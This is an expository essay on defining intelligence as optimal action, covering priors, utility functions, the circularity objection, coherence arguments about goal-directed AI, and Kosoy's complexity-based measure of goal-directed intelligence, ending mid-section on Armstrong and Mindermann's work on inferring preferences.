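# Defining Intelligence as Optimal Action: Priors, Utilities and Computational Limits

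## What does it mean to define intelligence as taking the best action?

Under one family of definitions, an agent is intelligent, or rational, to the extent that it takes the best action available to it. The idea is older than computers. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes intelligence as the ability to act successfully. He adds that economists call the same idea rationality, control theorists call it optimal control, and operations researchers call it optimal policies. Clear thinking and quick learning matter because they help an agent choose actions that are likely to achieve its objectives.

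Defining intelligence as taking the best action is incomplete until we specify what "best" means. An action is best for some purpose and, when its results are uncertain, best given some estimate of how likely they are. Anyone who uses the definition therefore has to supply a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be.

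### A driver, a bridge and a road

Suppose that a driver wants to get to town quickly. The bridge takes 10 minutes if it is open and 40 if it is closed, because the driver then has to turn back and go round. The road always takes 20. Write $p$ for the driver's probability that the bridge is open. The bridge then takes, on average,

$$10p + 40(1-p) = 40 - 30p$$

minutes, which is less than 20 only if $p$ exceeds 2/3. A driver who puts the probability at 90% expects a 13-minute trip over the bridge and should take it. At 50% the expected trip is 25 minutes, and the road is better.

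Suppose instead that the driver has to catch a train in 25 minutes and gains nothing by arriving early. Arriving within 25 minutes scores 1 and arriving later scores 0. The road is certain to score 1, and the bridge scores 1 with probability $p$, so the road is the better choice whenever $p < 1$, and the two routes tie when $p = 1$. Two drivers who both put $p$ at 90% should therefore take different routes if one wants a short trip and the other wants to catch the train.

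In this example, the driver is the agent, the system that chooses actions. The environment is the process that produces an observation after each action. There are two possible environments, one with the bridge open and one with it closed, and the driver does not know which is real. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The utility function assigns a number to each outcome or history, with higher numbers for better ones. In the first version of the example, utility is minus the travel time, and in the second it is 1 or 0. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the possible environments before it has observed anything. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

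The term "policy" becomes useful once the agent can learn something before it chooses. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Suppose the driver's prior that the bridge is open is 60%, and a radio bulletin that is correct nine times in ten reports on the bridge before the turn-off. With two possible reports and two routes, there are four policies.

| Policy | Average minutes | Chance of arriving within 25 minutes |
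|---|---|---|
| Always take the road | 20 | 100% |
| Always take the bridge | 22 | 60% |
| Take the bridge if the bulletin reports it open, otherwise the road | 15.4 | 96% |
| Take the road if the bulletin reports the bridge open, otherwise the bridge | 26.6 | 64% |

Following the radio bulletin is best for the driver who wants a short trip, but the best policy for the driver with a train to catch is to ignore it.

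Picking the best entry in a column is all that the formal definition does, for any number of policies and environments:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[u(h)]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $\mu$ is a possible environment and $w(\mu)$ is its prior probability. The history produced when the policy interacts with the environment is $h$, its utility is $u(h)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any remaining randomness in the environment. The "arg max" picks out the policy, or policies, with the largest sum. A policy is therefore optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility under the stated prior and utility function. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defined a perfectly rational agent in this way, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) still writes the choice of policy as an arg max of expected utility. The same sum also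 measures how far a policy falls short of the optimum. For example, a driver who always takes the road loses an average of 4.6 minutes compared with the best policy in the table.

An optimal policy may not exist, though. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a utility function under which an agent always does better by taking a particular action one step later, but never taking it is worse than taking it, so every policy can be improved. To rule out such cases, the paper requires the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can make only a very small difference to utility.

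Much of the AI literature uses a special kind of utility. The agent receives a number, the reward, as part of each observation, and the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards, often discounted so that later ones count for less. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare two such agents. One quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36; after 1,000 they are about 900 and 936. Which agent is better depends on how much weight the utility function gives to the distant future.

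### Best in fact and best given beliefs

The driver who is 90% sure the bridge is open drives to it and finds it closed. The trip takes 40 minutes, when the road would have taken 20. Under the definition, the driver still chose well, because the bridge was the best action given the driver's beliefs, even though the road was in fact the best action.

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, gives a more extreme example. A pedestrian sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes the pedestrian. Nobody would call the decision to cross idiotic. Legg and Hutter describe the reverse case, a game in which a foolish player can do better by luck. A questioner lays twenty \$10 notes on a table, points to each in turn, and asks "Yes or No?"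 A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player has settled on "Yes", but in that round, unknown to the player, "Yes" gets the player shot, so someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive.

If intelligence meant taking the action that turns out best, the dim player would have been the more intelligent one in that round. That is one reason to define intelligence by expected results. The textbook's reason is more practical. Nobody can build an agent that always does what turns out best, because that would require knowing the future. A specification has to refer to information the agent could have had when it acted.

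The two standards can conflict even when the agent knows that they do. In a version of the example with two bridges, exactly one is open, and the driver has no idea which. A bridge takes 10 minutes if it is open and 40 if it is closed, so each has an expected time of 25 minutes, while the road takes 20. The driver should take the road, despite knowing that it is not the fastest route. To have any chance of taking the fastest route, the driver would have to choose a bridge, which is slower on average.

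This does not excuse carelessness. A pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking has seen no truck, but the textbook chapter does not count that as rational. Crossing on so little information is too risky, and looking first was an available action with a better expected result. Similarly, at a prior of 60%, switching on the radio saves the driver who wants a short trip 4.6 minutes on average, so leaving it off is a mistake given what that driver wants.

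The phrase "given the agent's beliefs" is ambiguous because the probabilities used to judge an action can be the agent's or its designer's. When Russell and Subramanian describe the classical idea, the expectation uses the agent's own beliefs, which is why perfect rationality does not require omniscience. Their formal definition, however, uses the designer's probabilities over environments. The utility function is also external to the agent, and the agent need not represent it internally. Levine's agents carry their own model of the world, which may be wrong. In Levine's example, a delivery drone's map mislabels a highway as the destination, so the drone sets a pizza down in traffic. This was the best available action according to the drone's map, but a terrible one according to the probabilities of a designer who knows the area. The formula can be used with either set of probabilities, so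 two people may be unable to settle whether the drone acted intelligently if one is using the drone's probabilities and the other is using the designer's.

### Where the definition comes from and why people want it

Russell and Subramanian trace the classical idea back to Aristotle's ethics, to early work on choice under uncertainty by Antoine Arnauld and others, and to Mill's utilitarianism. They credit its formal version to Frank Ramsey (1931) and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1947). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to given ends.

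Artificial intelligence began with a narrower definition. In 1958, John McCarthy proposed that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. For the driver with 25 minutes, this rule correctly selects the road. With 15 minutes, it selects neither route because neither is guaranteed to work, whereas maximising expected utility selects the bridge if it has any chance of working. Russell objects to the logical version because the real world has no guarantees and is full of trade-offs. The textbook chapter accordingly describes a rational agent as one that "does the right thing", which depends on four things: the measure of performance (the utility function), the agent's prior knowledge (the prior), the actions it can perform (the range of possible policies), and what it has perceived so far (the history).

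Defining intelligence as taking the best action is appealing partly because the definition is general. Legg and Hutter wanted a concept that would apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. Tests built for people do not transfer well, since feats of memory and mental arithmetic, which once looked like hallmarks of intelligence, are trivial for a computer. The arg max does not refer to neurons, language or reasoning. Russell and Subramanian start with what an agent does and treat whether it thinks as a separate question, so a system that acts well without anything resembling deliberation can still count as intelligent.

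The other attraction of a definition of this kind is that, unlike an informal one, it can be used to prove theorems about agents. Russell and Subramanian propose choosing a desirable property, then designing a system that provably has it. The textbook's simple example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. If it gets a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean, it can be proved that no other agent has a higher expected score. If it also loses a point for every move, it does badly, because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean.

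### A prior for an agent with no experience

The driver's probabilities presumably came from earlier trips. An agent new to its world has no such record, and it faces an infinite list of possible environments, over which it cannot spread its probability evenly. The usual proposal in the theory of universal artificial intelligence is to give simpler environments more weight. Simplicity is measured by description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short description, since a small loop prints it, while a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition fixes a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any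 program). Changing to another reference machine adds at most the length of a translating program, which is the same for every object. The simplicity prior, also called the Solomonoff or universal prior, gives an environment of description length $K$ a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. Legg and Hutter find the same preference for simplicity in ordinary intelligence tests, where 10 is the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits those numbers and continues with 58. This prior is the basis of AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-maximising agent, and of universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's score for comparing agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this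 prior.

### Three difficulties

Three problems could keep the arg max from serving as a definition of intelligence: it may be circular, it depends on the prior and the utility function, and it may be too hard to compute.

The definition becomes circular when someone infers the utility function from the behaviour it is supposed to judge. A driver who believes the bridge is 90% likely to be open takes the road anyway. An onlooker can call this a poor choice, or can assume the driver had a train to catch, which would make it the best choice. If the onlooker can always assume a goal that justifies the action, every action is the best one for some utility function, and calling an agent intelligent gives no information about it.

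Fixing the utility function in advance removes that freedom, but the best action still depends on the prior. Two drivers who both want a short trip, but who assign probabilities of 60% and 70% to the same event, should take different routes, and the formula doesn't determine which probability is correct. A critic can fairly ask how much a judgment of intelligence depends on the agent and how much on the numbers the judge chose.

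Computation is a problem even when everyone agrees on the numbers. Four policies fit in a small table, but each further yes-or-no bulletin doubles the number of histories for which the driver needs an action, and ten bulletins make 1,024. Russell observes that nobody can maximise utility even on a chessboard, a tiny and fully visible piece of the world. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests that we may have to judge a decision relative to the agent's time and resources as well as its information. Russell and Subramanian made a more exact proposal, bounded optimality, which is to find the best program that a given machine can run.

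## Is the definition circular?

People who call the definition circular may have either of two objections. One is that we learn nothing if an intelligent agent is defined as one that takes the best action, and the best action as the one an intelligent agent would take. The other is that an observer can always attribute to an agent a goal that justifies its behaviour, such as a driver's need to catch a train. The first objection can be answered briefly. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have discussed the second on and off since the 1930s, and part of it still stands.

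### The wording

The definition is not circular. The formula for an optimal policy contains a prior, a utility function and a set of policies to compare, and it does not refer to intelligence or to what the agent under assessment will do. Anyone could therefore have worked out the best policy for the driver with the radio before the driver left home. A driver who then ignores that policy falls short of it, so the definition does not count whatever an agent does as intelligent.

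The philosophical essay *Rational choice* proceeds in the same order. It starts with the ends, meaning what a person would choose from the possible final outcomes, and counts it as rational to choose means that lead to them. Behaviour does supply the utility function here, but the definition isn't circular, because the choice that reveals the end is different from the choice being judged. For example, a driver who picks a 10-minute trip over a 40-minute one, when both are certain, shows that a shorter trip is one of their ends. We can then ask whether taking the bridge serves that end.

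### Two ways to make any policy optimal

The trouble starts when the same behaviour has to supply the goal and pass the test. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives a single action for each history, and define a utility function from it:

$$u_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ gives at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ produces a history with utility 1 in every environment, because the environment controls the observations but not the actions. The agent's expected utility is therefore 1 under any prior. No history has utility greater than 1, so $\pi$ is optimal.

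For example, suppose a robot only twitches, although it could also sit still or roll to its charger. Over three steps, there are 27 possible sequences of actions. The function $u_\pi$ gives 1 to three twitches in a row and 0 to the other 26 sequences. The twitching robot therefore scores 1, even if its battery then dies or the vibration starts a fire, while a more sensible robot that rolls to the charger when its battery runs low scores 0. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, uses the same example with a slightly different function, which gives 1 for each step that matches the policy. The twitching robot then scores 3, and a robot that visits the charger once and otherwise twitches scores 2.

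(A policy that chooses at random needs a small change, since it has no single correct action. Giving 1 to every action that the policy might take is enough. So is giving all histories the same utility, which makes every policy optimal at once.)

Fixing the utility function in advance does not help if the onlooker can still choose the prior. Suppose that the robot's utility is the sum of its rewards over 100 steps, and that there are two possible environments. In the ordinary one, a twitch earns 0.5 and any other action earns 1, so twitching is a waste of time. In the disaster environment a twitch also earns 0.5, but the first action that is not a twitch cuts the reward to 0, for that step and all later ones. Write $w$ for the prior probability of the disaster environment. Always twitching earns 50 for certain. Never twitching earns an average of

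$$0 \cdot w + 100(1-w),$$

which is less than 50 whenever $w$ is more than one half. At 60%, for example, the robot that never twitches expects 40. Twitching for a while and then stopping does worse than twitching throughout, because the robot gains no information by waiting: the two environments look exactly alike until it tries something else. So the robot should twitch to the end, and it will never find out whether it was wrong.

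We can do the same for any policy by replacing "not a twitch" with "not what the policy gives". The dogmatic prior theorem, a result about AIXI, extends the idea to priors that give some probability to every computable environment. An onlooker who can invent either the goal or the beliefs can therefore make any agent look optimal.

### Preferences read from purchases

Economists faced a version of this problem first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by their purchases, without referring to any psychological quantity behind them. On this approach, a shopper who buys tea when they could also afford coffee has revealed a preference for tea. *Revealed Preference Theory, Rationality, and Neoclassical Economics* (Keita, 2012) describes the aim as making economics a genuine empirical science. *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference* (Sakai, 2022) presents the theory as a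 bold challenge to the accepted doctrine of ordinal utility, which ranked goods by utility without measuring the distances between them.

This still rules out some behavior. A shopper who buys tea when coffee is affordable violates Samuelson's consistency condition, now known as the weak axiom, by buying coffee on another day when the same tea is affordable. But a single purchase can't violate the condition, and neither can a series of purchases described finely enough, since we might count tea on a cold day and tea on a warm day as different goods.

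Identifying preference with choice also makes some substantive claims trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. It is doubtful that everyone can compare teaching two people to read with helping two people live to sixty. But if a preference is just a choice, completeness is trivially true, because a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists therefore treat a preference as a judgment that explains a choice, which allows a person's choices to differ from their preferences.

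Amartya Sen made the best-known attack on the economic theory of choice in *Rational Fools* (1977). The theory uses one preference ordering to represent a person's interests and welfare, their idea of what ought to be done, and their actual choices. Sen wrote that such a person is rational only in the sense of "revealing no inconsistencies in his choice behaviour", and must be "a bit of a fool" to have no use for distinctions between these concepts. Suppose an employee stays late to help a colleague. The ordering that describes this choice ranks staying above going home. If the same ordering also measures welfare, the employee must be better off for having stayed, and self-sacrifice becomes impossible by definition. Sen called this "definitional egoism" and argued that economics must account for commitment, which can lead people to act against their own welfare.

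Sen was writing about motives, but the same problem affects a definition of intelligence. If a single preference ordering both describes what an agent does and sets the standard for judging it, the agent cannot make a mistake. For example, we would have to say that a driver who misread the map and ended up in a field preferred to go there.

### When are two outcomes the same?

Under the weak axiom, consistency can constrain choices, provided that we agree on when a person faces the same outcome twice. John Broome argued that the difficulty is in deciding when two outcomes are the same. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes two followers of David Hume, one extreme and one moderate. Both believe that no preference is irrational by itself, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Only the moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences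 are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Anyone who defines intelligence as optimal action and accepts any utility function is close to the moderate Humean, because they let the agent want anything but require it to pursue what it wants consistently.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out Broome's example of Maurice in detail. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences form a cycle. He explains that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. There are therefore two different outcomes in which he stays at home, and distinguishing them removes the cycle. From best to worst, his ranking is home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

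Maurice's explanation is reasonable enough. In a similar example from Sen, a guest chooses a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple but, when offered both apples, politely takes the small one. The worry is that the same manoeuvre works for any cycle. If we label every outcome with the option that the person turned down, no outcome appears in two different pairs, so no pattern of choices between pairs can be inconsistent and the axiom against cycles forbids nothing.

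Broome's remedy is to limit the splitting with rules about which preferences are rational. We could count two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between two outcomes when the difference gives them no reason to prefer one. Either way, we have to call some preferences unreasonable in themselves, which no Humean accepts. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean has to become extreme or stop being a Humean.

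James Dreier replies that Maurice can keep the cycle if he really cares about how the options relate to each other. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would take home-instead-of-Rome over mountaineering, a choice he could never face. Mamou answers with Mauricette, who has the same cycle for another reason. She loves skiing, and she loves Rome more, but Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would pass Dreier's test, yet she seems no less reasonable than Maurice. Mamou thinks that decision theory assumes a description of the options that already captures whatever matters to the agent, and that we need a separate theory of which descriptions are correct.

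That may be enough to save the moderate Humean. It helps an onlooker less, because an onlooker sees only Maurice's choices and needs other evidence that cowardice matters to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a more relaxed response, which accepts that everyone maximises expected utility under some description and uses the theory to organise what we know about a person's beliefs and desires, not as a standard that people can fail. This use is respectable, but it doesn't give us a definition of intelligence, which has to separate agents that act well from agents that act badly.

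### Limiting what utility may depend on

The debate reached AI through the claim that any very capable system will pursue goals. This claim rests on coherence arguments, which show that an agent whose preferences break certain axioms will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. A powerful agent would presumably avoid such losses, so it should look like a maximiser of expected utility. Shah accepts this but denies that the agent must therefore have goals. The twitching robot also maximises expected utility, as do an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A" and one that follows a table of random actions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't help much, because it assumes a preference ordering over outcomes. If an outcome is an entire history of the universe, we can always rank the history that happened above all the others.

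The obvious reply is that utility should not be allowed to depend on entire histories. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) tests the main version of this idea, in which utility depends only on the state of the world at a single instant. Suppose a traveller pays \$50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, \$50 to go on to Berkeley, and \$50 to return to San Francisco. If only states matter, the traveller has spent \$150 to end up in the same place and could have stayed there. But the traveller may enjoy round trips, which is a reason to pay if utility can depend on histories. Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) points out that people do enjoy such trips, and that an airline has not tricked someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

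Ngo thinks that the restriction to states rules out too much and also too little. It rules out some perfectly sensible goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot settles whether the author succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. And it fails to rule out the loop, because the traveller never returns to quite the same state. The traveller is older, has new memories, and may be sunburnt. No theorem prevents an agent from caring enormously about the sunburn. We could ignore such details and compare only the features that people consider important, but Ngo objects that the coherence arguments then no longer apply, and would rather talk openly about "goal-directedness", a notion that everyone can see is subjective. (Ngo has since lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence in the essay,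 though not in its broad conclusion.)

It seems too early to give up on the formal test, and the arithmetic alone supports this judgment.

 Suppose that someone decides, before watching a driver, that only the length of the trip counts as part of the outcome, and suppose that the driver believes the odds posted on a road sign. We then observe three choices:

- With the bridge 90% likely to be open, the driver takes the 20-minute road.
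- With the bridge 50% likely to be open, the driver takes the bridge.
- Offered a certain 10-minute trip or a certain 40-minute trip, the driver takes the 10-minute one.

Each choice makes sense for some driver. Together they do not. If $u(t)$ is the utility of a trip of $t$ minutes, the choices at 90% and 50% require

$$0.5\,u(10) + 0.5\,u(40) > u(20) > 0.9\,u(10) + 0.1\,u(40),$$

and therefore $u(40) > u(10)$, which contradicts the choice between the two certain trips. No utility function of travel time fits this driver. The description of the outcome was a human decision, as Ngo says it must be, but the driver could still fail the test.

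We will seldom see one driver face all three situations, so the test depends on counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the agent would do if the odds or the options were different. In an exchange with critics, Shah agreed that expected utility maximisation is not vacuous once we know this behaviour. For a bacterium searching for food, it is fairly obvious what the scarce resource is, and the axioms then have real content. Shah was criticising the abstract argument that starts only from the fact that a system is intelligent. A list of the actions the agent would take after every history is not enough, because $u_\pi$ comes from exactly such a list. We also need to describe outcomes without including the agent's own actions, and to see how the agent responds when the odds change.

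Limiting what utility may depend on never rules out the constant function, which gives every outcome the same value. This problem arises in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which examines when a group of agents amounts to a single agent. The paper models a system as a set of parts, each with a mechanism that governs its behaviour. A part counts as an agent if its mechanism is a best response to some utility function, however the other mechanisms are set. This definition already covers counterfactual behaviour, but every response is a best response under a constant utility function, so every part of every system qualifies as an agent. The paper notes that describing a system this way produces no false predictions but also no interesting ones.

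Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour changes under at least one change to the other mechanisms. The twitching robot fails this condition because it twitches whatever happens. But the condition still allows a constant utility function, so a part that reacts haphazardly to changes counts as an agent that adapts to its circumstances, even though it has nothing to gain by adapting. To exclude that case too, we would have to require a utility function under which some of the available policies do worse than others.

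### Prediction and what is inside the agent

Another reply to Shah is to define a system as goal-directed if modelling it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. We treat a chess program as trying to win because this lets us anticipate its moves without working through its code. Treating the robot as a maximiser of $u_\pi$ doesn't help us predict it, since we have to know what the robot will do before we can write the function down. We can predict the robot just as accurately, and more simply, by saying that it will twitch again.

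The proposal handles the robot well, but it makes goals depend on who is predicting. Many people who know little about computers predict their laptop's behaviour best by imagining that it wants something, but an engineer would not. We can reduce this dependence by looking for the shortest program that predicts the behaviour, though a program's length depends on the choice of reference machine.

Grace objects to judging an agent from the outside, and compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but we should expect the second one to leave once the argument is over. Similarly, a twitching creature might have preferences that its twitching does not serve. The existence of $u_\pi$ would not make the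 creature coherent, and if the creature could notice and correct the conflict, its behaviour would change.

Grace also points out that Shah's argument concerns what is possible, while people who worry about AI want to know what is likely. A system that starts out caring about money or clicks, and then becomes more consistent, will probably still care about money or clicks, only more consistently. It is unlikely to start caring about one exact sequence of twitches. Grace offers this cautiously, as a plausible guess, noting that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent.

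The definition is not circular if we can read the utility function from the agent's mechanism, because the mechanism and the behaviour are separate evidence. This is easy for a program with an explicit utility function in its code. Shah agrees that such a program would usually be goal-directed, since a function that someone has written out must be fairly simple. Reading the utility function is much harder for an animal or a large neural network. Grace admits that it is unclear which parts of a creature count as preferences, and suggests looking for whatever tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This method relies on behaviour again, although on a much wider sample than the one act we wanted to judge.

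### Which versions are circular?

The definition is circular if we can infer a utility function or prior of any form from the behaviour we are judging. The twitching robot would then count as just as intelligent as the engineer who built it.

The definition is not circular if the judge states the utility function and prior in advance, as in the textbook example where a vacuum cleaner earns a point for each clean square. The verdict is then relative to that standard. The robot does very badly if judged on keeping its battery charged, even though its behavior would be optimal by some other standard. The definition is also not circular if we infer the utility function and prior from the agent's mechanism, or from some of its choices, and then use them to judge other choices without changing how we describe the outcomes.

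A chess player who loses a game can always say that losing was the aim, and we cannot refute this from that game alone. But the claim implies that the player will pass up a checkmate in the next game. If the player takes the checkmate, we can drop the claim or suppose a more complicated goal, such as losing the first game and winning the second. Measures of goal-directedness based on description length are meant to penalize this added complexity.

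## Can simplicity separate real goals from invented ones?

A goal invented to excuse a piece of behaviour usually takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself. A function that rewards a robot for following a table of 1,000 random actions has to include the table. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, but a program that plays chess well is much harder to produce. This suggests a test: behaviour may be goal-directed only if "the best policy for this utility function and this prior" is much shorter than a direct description of the behaviour. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy turned this idea into a definition.

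### Kosoy's definition

The obvious way to measure cheapness is by description length, but this seems to fail at once. The phrase "the best policy for utility function $u$ and prior $w$" is itself a description of a policy. If $K$ stands for description length, every policy $\pi$ that is uniquely optimal for $u$ and $w$ satisfies

$$K(\pi) \le K(u) + K(w) + \text{a constant}.$$

The shortest description of the behaviour can therefore never be much longer than the shortest description of the goal and beliefs behind it, even for a perfect chess player.

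Kosoy's first remedy was to count computation as well as length. The short description of the perfect chess player leaves all the work of finding good moves undone, and a player who has to move within a minute needs a program that has done much of this work in advance. Kosoy represents a policy as a machine with finitely many internal states, run by a circuit that a program writes out. The cost of the policy, $C(\pi)$, is a weighted sum of five quantities:

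- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which reflects the time needed to run the policy
- the memory needed to run it
- the time the program takes to write the circuit
- the memory the program needs while doing so

The last two resemble the resources needed to train a system, and the circuit's time and memory resemble those needed to use it afterwards. Times enter as logarithms, so searching through every string of $n$ bits, which takes about $2^n$ steps, counts about as much as writing $n$ bits into the program. The weights set how much each resource counts.

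A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$, for a positive number $g$, if there are a prior $w$ and a utility function $u$ such that every policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{w}[u] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{w}[u] \;\Longrightarrow\; C(\pi') \ge D(w_0 \,\|\, w) + C(u) + g.$$

The condition on the left picks out the policies that do at least as well as $\pi$, judged by $w$ and $u$. On the right, $C(u)$ is the cost of a program and circuit that evaluate the utility function, and $D(w_0 \,\|\, w)$ is the cost of the prior. $w_0$ is a version of the simplicity prior that uses cost in place of description length. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how poorly $w$ approximates $w_0$ and is infinite if $w$ rules out anything that $w_0$ allows. Finally, $g$ is the number of bits by which the cost of the lowest-cost policy that does at least as well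 as $\pi$ exceeds the combined cost of the goal and the beliefs.

Suppose it takes 3,000 bits to describe the rules of chess and the value of winning, and 1,000 bits to describe the prior. Suppose also that any policy that wins as often as a certain program takes at least 50,000 bits to describe. The program's goal-directed intelligence is then at least 50,000 − 3,000 − 1,000 = 46,000. The program doesn't have to play perfectly, because the definition compares it only with policies that do at least as well. If no finite machine can match a policy, $g$ is infinite and Kosoy calls the policy perfectly goal-directed.

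Kosoy later noticed that description length is enough. The simplicity prior mixes computable environments, but no program can compute the mixture. The best policy for this prior can be described in a few words, but no computer can run it, and a policy that a computer can run may need a very long program to do nearly as well. The gap therefore reappears when we replace $C$ with $K$ and $w_0$ with the simplicity prior. Kosoy still finds the version with computation costs interesting.

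### Scoring the invented goals

The twitching robot scores about zero. A policy always does at least as well as itself, so we can put $\pi$ in place of $\pi'$, which gives

$$g \le C(\pi) - C(u) - D(w_0 \,\|\, w).$$

"Always twitch" takes only a few bits to specify, so no choice of goal or prior can raise the robot's score above that. A robot that follows a long random table has a larger $C(\pi)$, but a utility function that rewards following the table takes just as many bits to specify, so the difference is again about zero. The constant utility function does no better, because it makes all policies equally good, and the simplest of them, which might well be twitching, sets the limit on $g$.

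A commenter discussing the definition objected that $u_\pi$, which wraps a policy in a reward function, is only slightly more complex than the policy itself. Kosoy answered that this overhead is very large for her purposes. A high score requires a utility function far simpler than the policy, so the overhead must be "substantially negative". The commenter replied that any way of compressing the reward function would also compress the policy, so the reward function could never become far simpler than the policy. Kosoy agreed that this is true of $u_\pi$, but the definition allows us to look for a different utility function. Chess programs pass because checking for a win is much simpler than achieving one.

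Kosoy also thinks that nobody can cheat by hiding the policy in the prior, but this seems wrong for the formula as it stands. Suppose a robot follows a random table of actions for 100 steps, and an environment gives it a reward of 1 per step until it departs from the table and 0 from then on. Let the prior $w$ give this environment 99% and divide the other 1% as $w_0$ does. Every environment then keeps at least a hundredth of its reference weight, so the divergence is at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, however complicated the table is. If rewards never exceed 1 per step, the robot's expected total reward is at least 99, while that of a policy that departs from the table after $m$ steps is at most $0.99m + 1$. To match the robot, a policy has to copy at least 99 of the 100 entries, which makes it nearly as complex as the whole table. The robot therefore gets a high score for following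 an arbitrary table.

Swapping the two priors in the divergence would probably fix this, because $D(w \,\|\, w_0)$ penalizes the tailor-made environment for nearly all of its complexity. But the swapped version would no longer forbid priors that rule environments out.

### What the definition leaves open

Like description length, $g$ depends on the reference machine, but Kosoy argues that changing the machine shifts it by at most a constant, a guarantee that universal intelligence lacks. The constant can be large, so a score of 50 bits on one machine may mean little, while a score of a billion is more likely to stay high on another. In the version without computation costs, the set of perfectly goal-directed policies doesn't depend on the machine, and every policy in it is uncomputable.

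Several other properties are conjectures. Kosoy expects that a computable process which picks policies at random will seldom produce one with a high score. A more precise conjecture is that the average score of the policies it produces is at most proportional to the cost of the process. She also asked how hard it is to calculate $g$ for a given policy.

The most important conjecture was that intelligent agents have well-defined goals. Formally, the conjecture was that if a policy scores high enough for two different pairs of prior and utility function, the best policy for one pair must be almost the best for the other. Kosoy came to think that this formal statement is false, although another version might hold. Without such a result, a high score is evidence that a policy is pursuing a goal, but we may be unable to tell which one.

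### Can we read the goals of someone who makes mistakes?

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, runs into more trouble when an agent is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation wants to recover both parts. (Knowing the whole policy means that watching for longer cannot help.)

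Three absurd pairs always fit:

- a planner that ignores the reward function and always gives the observed policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise
- a planner that takes the smallest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise

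All three absurd pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. We can compute the policy from any pair that fits by giving the reward function to the planner, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair adds only a few instructions to the policy, so in a reasonable programming language it is at most a small constant more complex than the simplest pair.

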